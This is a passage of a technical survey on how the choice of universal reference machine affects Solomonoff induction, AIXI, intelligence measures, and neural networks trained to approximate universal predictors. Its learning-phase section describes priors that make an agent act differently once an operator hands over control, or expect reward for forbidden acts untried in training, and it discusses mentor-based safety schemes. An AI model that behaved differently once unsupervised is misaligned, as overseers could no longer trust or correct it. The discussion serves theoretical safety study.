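Most people would say that the dogmatic machine is unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree, but it is difficult to find a rule that excludes it. Rathmanner and Hutter had proposed that a natural machine should contain no extreme biases, and suggested testing whether it has a short compiler on some machine that everyone accepts. Leike and Hutter consider a stricter test, which requires short compilers in both directions, and work out how their own machines would do. Leike's thesis adds a third test, based on what Leike calls the Gödel prior.

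| Prior | What the ordinary machine needs to run the bad machine's programs | What the bad machine needs to run the ordinary machine's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | descriptions of U and of m | m bits |
| Dogmatic | descriptions of U, π and ε | −log₂ ε bits, rounded up |
| Gödel | descriptions of U and of a system of arithmetic | 0 bits |

The stricter test excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of a million steps requires a compiler of a million bits. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.01, running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits, because the rescaled weight of ξ, 0.0099, is more than 2⁻⁷. In the other direction, the compiler needs an interpreter for U and a description of π, which is short if π is "always choose action 0". The test also requires an accepted machine to start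 from, and Müller's search had not produced one.

A better reason to distrust the dogmatic machine is that it gives the threat "pay 0 forever after any deviation" a very short codeword and the promise "pay 1 forever after any deviation" a long one. In an ordinary programming language, these programs are about equally short, so promises and threats should have similar weights. This makes it plausible that an ordinary language wouldn't produce such extreme behaviour, but the argument covers only a few simple programs and proves nothing about the whole prior. An exact balance isn't obviously neutral either. If promises and threats were equally likely, deviating would be worth about 1/2, and the agent would abandon any policy from which it expected less.

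The Gödel prior shows that two machines can behave identically and still lead to different agents. It targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which follows a program only after finding a proof that the program never overstates its own value. Leike assumes that AIXItl looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and changes the reference machine so that at step k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in those axioms. If it finds one, it reports a value of 2, even though values never exceed 1.

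If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the new machine behaves exactly like the old one. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would now imply that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore approves no programs, however much time it has. No test based on compiler length or on a machine's output could exclude the new machine, although a person reading its code would notice the pointless search.

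### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, so this might seem to be a kind of optimality that bad machines can't take away. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments:

1. Suppose some rival matches a policy π in every environment and beats it in at least one.
2. The two policies must then differ. Take a shortest history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions.
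3. Build an environment that first replays the observations and rewards from that history. If the agent then takes π's action, the environment pays 1 forever. If it takes any other action, the environment pays 0 forever.
4. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.
5. In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts step 1.

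Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since π does better than some rival in each. Even an agent that always walks into a wall has them, because the class includes an environment that gives a large reward for walking into that wall at the right moment. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose at random. If π takes some action with probability 0.6 and the rival takes it with probability 0.5, π still has the higher expected reward in an environment that rewards that action.

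Considering fewer environments doesn't help much, because the ones in the proof are very simple and many smaller classes contain them. A class without irreversible choices would exclude them, but AIXI is meant for the full class. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, a 2023 paper discussed below, says that AIXI was "initially thought to be pareto optimal". AIXI is still Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy.

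### Intelligence on another machine

Changing the universal machine reversed the ranking of two toy policies. Leike and Hutter showed that it can also move AIXI almost all the way from the top of the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale to the bottom.

The easiest way to make AIXI score badly is to keep AIXI the same and change how the test weights environments. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and a reward of 1 forever if it starts with any other action. If the test gives this environment a weight of 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the others in the same proportions as before, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The bias has a short description because it depends only on AIXI's first action.

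Making AIXI score badly is harder if the test stays the same. The agent with the lowest score is the one Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises expected reward. No program can compute its policy exactly, but with a discount of 0.99, a table of its actions for the first 459 steps closely approximates it. A dogmatic prior for this table's policy makes AIXI follow it and score near the minimum.

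But the dogmatic prior keeps an agent obedient only while the agent expects more than ε reward from obeying, and the twin's policy is meant to minimize reward. If the expected reward ever fell to one in a billion, ε would have to be smaller still, and the compiler would need at least 30 bits instead of 7. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable ε always exists, but not how small it is. A 7-bit compiler is therefore enough to make AIXI mediocre, though making it fail almost completely may require a universal machine that needs a much longer compiler.

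The same construction can give a bad policy a high intelligence score. If we use a dogmatic prior for π both to build AIXI and to score it, AIXI gets the top score and behaves almost exactly like π, so π's score is close to the top too. Any computable policy can therefore be almost as intelligent as possible on some universal machine. Leike and Hutter give "do nothing" as an example. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when its intelligence is maximal, so balanced Pareto optimality also depends on the machine.

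Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", and researchers have drawn different lessons from this. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that any claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective, because what a program does depends on the machine that interprets it. This goes further than the theorems, which concern how to weight environments. Once someone has specified the weights, a policy has a definite score. Alexander and Hutter suggest in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) that dependence on the choice of machine could even be useful, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments have short programs would measure intelligence at chess.

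*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, any intelligence measure that takes a weighted average of performance over environments equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor. That environment behaves like one of the averaged environments, chosen at random at the start with probabilities given by the weights. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a single environment in which to test agents, even though the measure refers to all computable environments.

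More recent descriptions of AIXI still differ on how much freedom this leaves. *From AGI to ASI* describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. That is a fair description of the preference for short programs, but the principles don't determine which machine to use. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free" and acknowledges that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in almost any environment.

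### Symmetric machines

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good reference machine should have, and one proposed answer is symmetry between reward and punishment. Legg and Veness (2011) had already used this idea in a practical test, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment with rewards from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determined whether the signs of all its rewards were reversed. An agent that acts at random then scores zero on average, because its expected rewards in the two versions of each environment cancel out.

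Alexander and Hutter turned this into a theorem for rewards between −1 and 1. They modify a machine so that every program must start with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the machine works as before. After NEG, it exchanges rewards and punishments throughout. Every environment then has a mirror image with a program of the same length. If π̄ is the policy that treats rewards as π treats punishments, and the reverse, then

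Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).

A policy that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so it must score exactly zero on a symmetric machine. "Always go left" is such a policy, so this corrects one of the oddities of the earlier three-environment example, in which it beat a policy that responded to evidence.

Alexander and colleagues proved that the stronger principle follows from a weaker one, that π and π̄ shouldn't get the same score unless that score is zero. Their proof uses an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then acts as π or as π̄ throughout. Exchanging rewards and punishments only relabels the sides of the coin, so this agent is its own mirror image and, by the weaker principle, must score zero. Its score is also the average of the scores of π and π̄, so those two scores must be opposites. The main technical work was to define such an agent as a mathematical function, which has no memory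 to store the result of the toss.

Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale but leaves most of the weights open. Consider an environment that first gives a reward of 0.1, then gives 0.9 for going left and −0.9 for going right. Its mirror image reverses the sign of every reward. An agent that goes left after a positive first reward and right after a negative one scores 1.0 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, an average of 0.9. If left and right are exchanged in both environments, the same agent averages −0.9. A symmetric machine can give the first pair nine times the weight of the second, so that the agent scores 0.72 across the four environments. It can also give the second pair nine times the weight of the first, so that the agent scores −0.72.

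Alexander and Hutter describe a more extreme case, a symmetric machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment and its mirror image. In that environment, the agent submits a computer program and receives a reward of −0.51. The program is then run, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it ever halts. The sign of an agent's intelligence therefore depends mainly on whether its program halts, which no general procedure can determine.

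Symmetry doesn't exclude dogmatic priors either. If π ignores rewards and every deviation leads to a reward of exactly 0 forever, reversing the signs of the rewards leaves this penalty unchanged, because minus zero is zero. Adding POS and NEG to the dogmatic machine therefore leaves an agent that is 99% sure that deviating will end its rewards. It still prefers the 0.02 per step from following π to the at most 0.0099 it expects from deviating.

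We could require more symmetries. Alexander and Hutter suggest, as an exercise, a machine that treats all ways of renaming the actions alike. In the left-right example, this would give the two pairs equal weights and the agent a score of zero. But each new symmetry removes some of the structure in the prior that makes learning possible, and a predictor that is neutral between all computable ways of renaming its data can't learn at all, so someone has to decide which symmetries are reasonable to require.

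Legg and Veness offer some evidence that the problem is milder in practice. On runs of 100,000 steps, their test ranked agents in the order they expected, from random action through several standard learning methods to an approximation of AIXI. The results stayed much the same when they varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape and the order in which it wrote observations and rewards. They acknowledge that this is a single data point, since all the variants were closely related. On shorter runs, the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. The experiment shows that a simple machine can give sensible results, but it didn't include any machine designed to give misleading ones.

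### A learning phase

A dogmatic prior lasts only because the agent never deviates, so an operator could counter it by overriding the agent's choices during a learning phase and making it try many different actions. This works very well against the prior in the worked example, because the first forced deviation that earns anything above 0 rules out ν and leaves the agent with ξ.

No fixed length of forced exploration is enough for every machine, although for any one prior a long enough phase removes most threats of this kind. Suppose the 99% is spread over environments that start punishing deviations only after step N, with a share of 1/(N(N+1)) for each N. After 100 steps of forced exploration, the remaining threats have about the same weight as ξ, and after 10,000 steps they have about a hundredth of ξ's weight. But another prior can put nearly all its weight on a threat that begins just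 after the operator hands over control. The machine that defines this prior only has to encode the time of the handover, and it can still run the ordinary machine's programs with 7 extra bits.

The operator must also decide what to try. A prior might lead the agent to expect an enormous reward for an act that nobody would permit during training, such as destroying the sun, and the agent would still expect it when training ended. If we trust the prior about untested acts, we might also trust an agent that uses it to explore sensibly without an operator. A learning phase is most useful when the prior is too biased for the agent to explore well but doesn't give it strong beliefs about untested acts, and it's hard to say in advance which machines have such priors.

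Legg and Veness make a related claim about intelligence tests. They expect AIXI to score highly on any machine if it can first train on sample environments from that machine. This is reasonable if the samples reveal the test's biases regardless of what the agent does. It is less convincing if the agent chooses its own actions during training, because a dogmatic prior can make AIXI expect hell for deviating in the samples too.

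Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the single learning phase with periods of learning from trusted mentors that become rarer but never stop. At step t, one of the mentors takes over with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly lengthens. With a discount of 0.99, their formulas imply that a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

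They prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. Their bound depends on the machine only through ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on an ordinary machine, switching to the dogmatic machine raises this term from 693 to at most 698. The compiler constant matters about as little here as it does for a predictor's total error, because the mentors supply evidence about actions the agent wouldn't have chosen.

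Ebtekar and Cohen then use pessimism for safety. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose, so it avoids unfamiliar actions. If its expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. For a large enough L, the agent never causes an event that a short program could recognise unless a mentor has already caused it. Like the dogmatic agent, this one avoids what it hasn't tried, and it also avoids improvements that none of its mentors would ever attempt.

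## From 2022: computable approximations and trained networks

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so any working predictor must replace the universal prior with something computable. The theorems that limit the reference machine's influence are about the exact prior and may not hold for its replacement.

### A dilemma about approximation

Defenders of universal priors have a standard reply to each of two objections. When critics object that the prior depends on the machine, defenders reply that any two universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that programs can approximate it. Neth argues that the two replies undermine each other, because computable approximations need not converge:

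1. An approximation that someone can actually use is a computable probability measure p.
2. Putnam's recipe, applied to p, produces a computable sequence D whose probability under p is zero.
3. A different approximation p′ may give D a positive probability. Every approximation must miss its own sequence, but nothing forces it to miss the other's.
4. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees convergence only between priors that agree on which events have probability zero. Since p and p′ disagree about D, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

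Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. It implies that p′ must assign positive probability to shared evidence driving the two measures apart, with the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event approaching 1.

Neth's example pairs a predictor that treats every bit as a coin toss with one that is certain of endless zeros. If only zeros arrive, the first gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 forever, and the second gives it 1. Neither predictor looks much like Solomonoff's prior, but the two toy machines from the introduction lead to the same result. The "zeros machine" reserves its one-bit codeword for endless zeros, and the "alternation machine" reserves it for 0101… Suppose Ann approximates the prior of the zeros machine and Bob that of the alternation machine, and each can run only two programs, the one-bit program and the copying program.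 After rescaling, the one-bit program has a weight of 4/5 and the copying program 1/5.

Two zeros in a row rule out alternation, so Bob gives every further bit a probability of 1/2. Ann soon becomes almost certain of each further zero. The complete toy priors would both have come to predict endless zeros, but the approximations disagree for as long as the zeros continue. Ann initially thought this outcome 80% likely.

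Bob could fix this case by adding one more program, but Putnam's argument shows that no budget fixes every case. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but Neth points out that their users would then share an assumption that goes beyond computability, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender might also say that the incomputable prior expresses their real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior.

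The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations often disagree. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program prefix of n bits 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. It competes well with every predictor with a short, fast program. Two such approximations, built on different machines, should therefore learn any pattern that has a short, fast program on both machines.

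However, the choice of machine now affects how long this takes. If a program is c bits longer on another machine, it gets only 2^(−c) of its previous computing time. Even if the compiler takes no time to run, a calculation that took one second takes 17 minutes with a 10-bit compiler and about 4 × 10²² years with a 100-bit one. With the 100-bit compiler, the ideal predictor would lose at most 100 extra bits.

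### Training a network on random programs

A neural network can learn an approximation instead of searching through programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that Solomonoff's prior is easy to sample from, although nobody can calculate it. To draw a sample, one feeds coin flips to a universal machine and records the output.

Suppose a network trains on many such outputs to minimise the logarithmic loss of its predictions. If 90% of the outputs that begin with 0000 continue with another 0, the best prediction after 0000 is a 90% chance of 0. The same holds after every other beginning, so a network with the lowest possible loss reproduces the prior's predictions. It behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule to the programs, although nobody programmed it to do so.

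Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimal language BF that Legg and Veness used for their intelligence test. BrainPhoque's seven instructions move along a memory tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, jump between matching brackets in the program, or print. The generator skips unmatched brackets, so every random program is valid. Because some programs never stop, each ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 printed symbols from an alphabet of 17. The training loss ignored everything after a program's last symbol, which corresponds to Solomonoff's correction for missing probability.

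Most random programs do nothing interesting. To sample more efficiently, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave instructions unequal probabilities, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. As with a biased coin, the result is still a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine, so they were also choosing a reference machine.

They trained five kinds of network:

- plain recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward;
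- LSTMs, recurrent networks with better control over what they remember;
- recurrent networks with an added stack;
- recurrent networks with an added tape;
- Transformers, the design behind large language models, which can look back at all the earlier symbols in a window.

Each came in three sizes, with three random starting points per size. Training took 500,000 updates of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

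The ideal loss can't be calculated, so the researchers compared the networks' losses with an upper limit on it. If a program with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ printed a sequence, the exact prior's loss on that sequence is at most 40 bits. All the networks did better than this limit, even though they were never given the programs. The limit is loose, so beating it doesn't show that a network is close to the ideal. Larger networks generally did better, and all the networks did worse on the outputs of longer programs.

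In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. This allowed a stricter comparison, because an algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction for these sources. The largest Transformer matched this prediction, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses, at least for this much smaller class.

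Training on random programs also made the Transformers slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the LSTMs trained this way transferred best to the sources with varying memory. But Transformers trained directly on those sources or tasks failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length used in training, whereas a true universal predictor would improve as a sequence grew.

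Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee universality. All their programs came from one language, so the experiments don't measure how much another language would have changed the networks. One could train on the outputs of many universal machines. Young's prior over priors describes the ideal learner for that case, but Young concedes that this ideal is as incomputable as Solomonoff's.

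### When small training errors become large

A trained network never matches the ideal mixture exactly. Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng studied the consequences in October 2026 in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They measure the mismatch by η, the extra log loss in bits that the network suffers over a whole sequence, averaged over sequences from the training mixture. If a source μ has weight w in the mixture, the network's expected total squared error on that source satisfies

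total squared error ≤ 1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

This error adds the squared errors for both possible symbols. If w is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the exact mixture's total error is at most 14. For a network with an η of only 0.01 bits, the upper bound is about 11,500.

Li and Teng prove that the term η/w is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many sources. Suppose only one training sequence in a million begins with a certain string. A network could guess 1/2 for the 10,000 symbols after that string and predict perfectly everywhere else. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss to each such sequence, or 0.01 bits on average over all sequences, so training hardly penalises it. But if a deterministic source always begins with that string, the network's total squared error on that source rises by 5,000.

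The network does much better on average. If we draw test sources with the same weights as in training, its expected total error exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most 0.7η, or 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do very badly on a few rare sources and still do very well on a broad test.

A change of reference machine alters which sources are rare. Suppose a network trains on the prior of machine U and we test it on sources drawn from the prior of machine V. As mentioned earlier, a difference of up to c bits in program lengths can change a source's weight by a factor of up to C = 4ᶜ (2ᶜ from the lengths themselves and another 2ᶜ from rescaling the weights). Li and Teng's bound becomes

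extra squared error ≤ 0.69 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(C · η) )²,

where "extra" means beyond the error of an exact predictor for V's own mixture.

| | 10-bit compiler | 100-bit compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Factor C | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Limit on extra error if η = 0 | 14 | 139 |
| Limit on extra error if η = 0.01 | 7,900 | 1.1 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Value of η at which C · η = 1 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

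The limit grows in proportion to the compiler's length for an exact predictor, but exponentially for an approximate one. If reasonable machines differ by hundreds of bits, as Kolmogorov guessed, the limit is useless for any network anyone could train. The real effect could be far smaller, though, because this is only an upper limit. Li and Teng's proof that large errors are unavoidable covers only an unfavourable network on certain rare sources, not typical networks tested on two ordinary languages.

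Their theory also suggests giving important but rare tasks more weight in the training mixture. Suppose a family of such tasks has a total weight of 2⁻²⁰. With an η of 0.01, the limit on the extra error for this family is again about 7,900. If 1% of the training sequences come from the family, the limit falls to about 9 for the same η. This remedy is practical, but someone has to decide which tasks are important. The theory also assumes that test sequences are no longer than the training sequences, so it can't explain the Transformers' failure on longer ones.

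### Do ordinary networks favour simple functions?

Sampling from a Solomonoff prior can't fully explain why these networks succeed on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a network could fit all its training data and still give any output on inputs it hasn't seen. So the network must have some bias of its own, even before training.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this bias suits the real world. Nearly all possible data sets are incompressible, but the ones people care about are highly structured. In their view, neural networks favour the same kind of structure, so the no-free-lunch theorems may do little to limit machine learning in practice.

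Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had already found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. But researchers couldn't vary this bias much, so they couldn't tell whether it or some other property of the networks caused good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a way to vary the bias.

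They studied functions that take seven bits and return one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct "words" needed to build the string. A string of 128 zeros needs far fewer words than an irregular string.

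Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and used the smooth response function tanh. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. This gives the network's prior, the probability of each function before training. With tanh units, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions, so they could compare strongly and weakly biased versions of the same network.

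Even the weakly biased network, with a spread of 8, gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Complex functions are so numerous, however, that most of the total probability measured for this network still went to them. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probabilities fall only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 together are about a trillion times as probable as those of complexity 20. The network with a spread of 1 had a nearly flat measured distribution over complexity.

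Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets.

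They also used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training, multiplying the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of how well the best functions at that level fit the data. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that the trained networks learned, for several targets and training-set sizes. This suggests that the prior, more than the details of the training procedure, determines which kind of function a network finds.

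The researchers also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and a wider spread of starting weights again led to more errors on new images. This evidence is less direct because they couldn't calculate the full Bayesian prediction for networks of this size and used a different measure of complexity.

### Is everything an approximation of Solomonoff induction?

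Mingard and colleagues see a possible link between their results and Solomonoff induction, since both keep every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. They say much more work is needed to tell whether the link is superficial or profound. Solomonoff had made a stronger claim in 1997, calling algorithmic probability a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data.

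Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine. To see why, take a bad predictor that always gives a 90% probability to the next bit being different from the last. Build a machine V as follows:

1. If the first input bit is 0, V uses the remaining coin flips to print a sequence with exactly the probabilities that the bad predictor assigns.
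2. If the first input bit is 1, V waits for a million steps and then treats the rest of the input as an ordinary universal machine would.

V is universal, with a one-bit compiler. The usual way to approximate its prior is to stop every program after a fixed number of steps. With a limit of a million steps, only the bad predictor's sequences remain, so the rescaled approximation is the bad predictor. A higher limit would bring the approximation closer to V's full prior, as the definition requires.

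We could exclude V by allowing only natural machines, but then we would again have to find a natural machine. Limiting the size of a machine's instructions would not exclude V, because its instructions are short.

The objection is especially strong for functions of seven bits. Each one is a string of 128 bits, so its complexity on an ordinary machine can't be much more than 128. If reasonable machines differ by hundreds of bits, switching machines can change a function's complexity by more than the difference between the simplest and most complex functions. At this scale, "close to Kolmogorov complexity" means little unless the machine is specified.

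Sterkenburg also doubts that the gold standard is a useful guide. It provides no way to tell which approximation will predict better in the near future. The standard was chosen because it is guaranteed to learn all computable patterns, but no computable approximation has that guarantee. The remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks it would be more useful to study which biases a learning method has and which data they suit.

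The best reply is that Mingard and colleagues named a particular bias and tested it. They identified a measure of complexity, weakened the preference for functions that are simple by that measure, and found that performance fell much more on simple targets than on complex ones. A measure that ranked irregular functions as simple would have failed this test. The results also don't depend on one compression method. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis also used the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for a function, and Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results.

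This reply successfully defends the experiments, but it doesn't show that the networks approximate a universal prior. Sterkenburg already accepts that the finding is interesting and that the mathematics of compression may help to analyse it. The networks succeed because they favour functions with a certain kind of regularity and the targets have this regularity, an explanation that doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior.

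### Does generalisation require universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with part of this criticism. They ask what simplicity is relative to in Goldblum and colleagues' argument, and why we should prefer it. Past success can't settle the matter, as their toy model of evolution illustrated.

In that model, whose inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, every surviving rule returned 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. With arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, two such rules are

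f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

For x = 0, f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9. The size of the hypothesis set gives no reason to prefer f₁. Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small set, because a large set is likely to contain functions that fit the data by luck, but f₁ belongs to the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and f₂ to the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a bias from outside the data. They propose the universal prior with a tape of stored knowledge. Their main argument for it is its bound against any predictor we could realistically build.

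Ebtekar and colleagues also cite early evidence that real networks favor short programs. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs because they can encode small circuits, and Transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to general-purpose computers. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and whether it persists under practical training methods.

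The argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be universal. Mingard and colleagues' networks generalise well on simple targets with a bias that nobody has shown to cover all programs. Ebtekar and colleagues' conclusion is more modest than their title, since they call algorithmic information theory the only known answer to the problem, not the only possible one. Their bound applies to an incomputable predictor, and they acknowledge that for any computable predictor, another that is about as fast outperforms it without limit on some sequence.

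They therefore offer universal induction as a baseline against which to measure real systems. This baseline is more informative when there is more data. If two reasonable machines differ by 500 bits, we learn almost nothing by comparing a network with the ideal on a 128-bit function. Over a trillion symbols of text, the same 500 bits hardly affect the average loss, so the choice of machine would not explain a large gap between a language model and the ideal. But nobody can compute the ideal loss. Researchers can bound it from above by finding a better compressor, which would prove that the model falls short, but no general method can prove that a model is close to the ideal.
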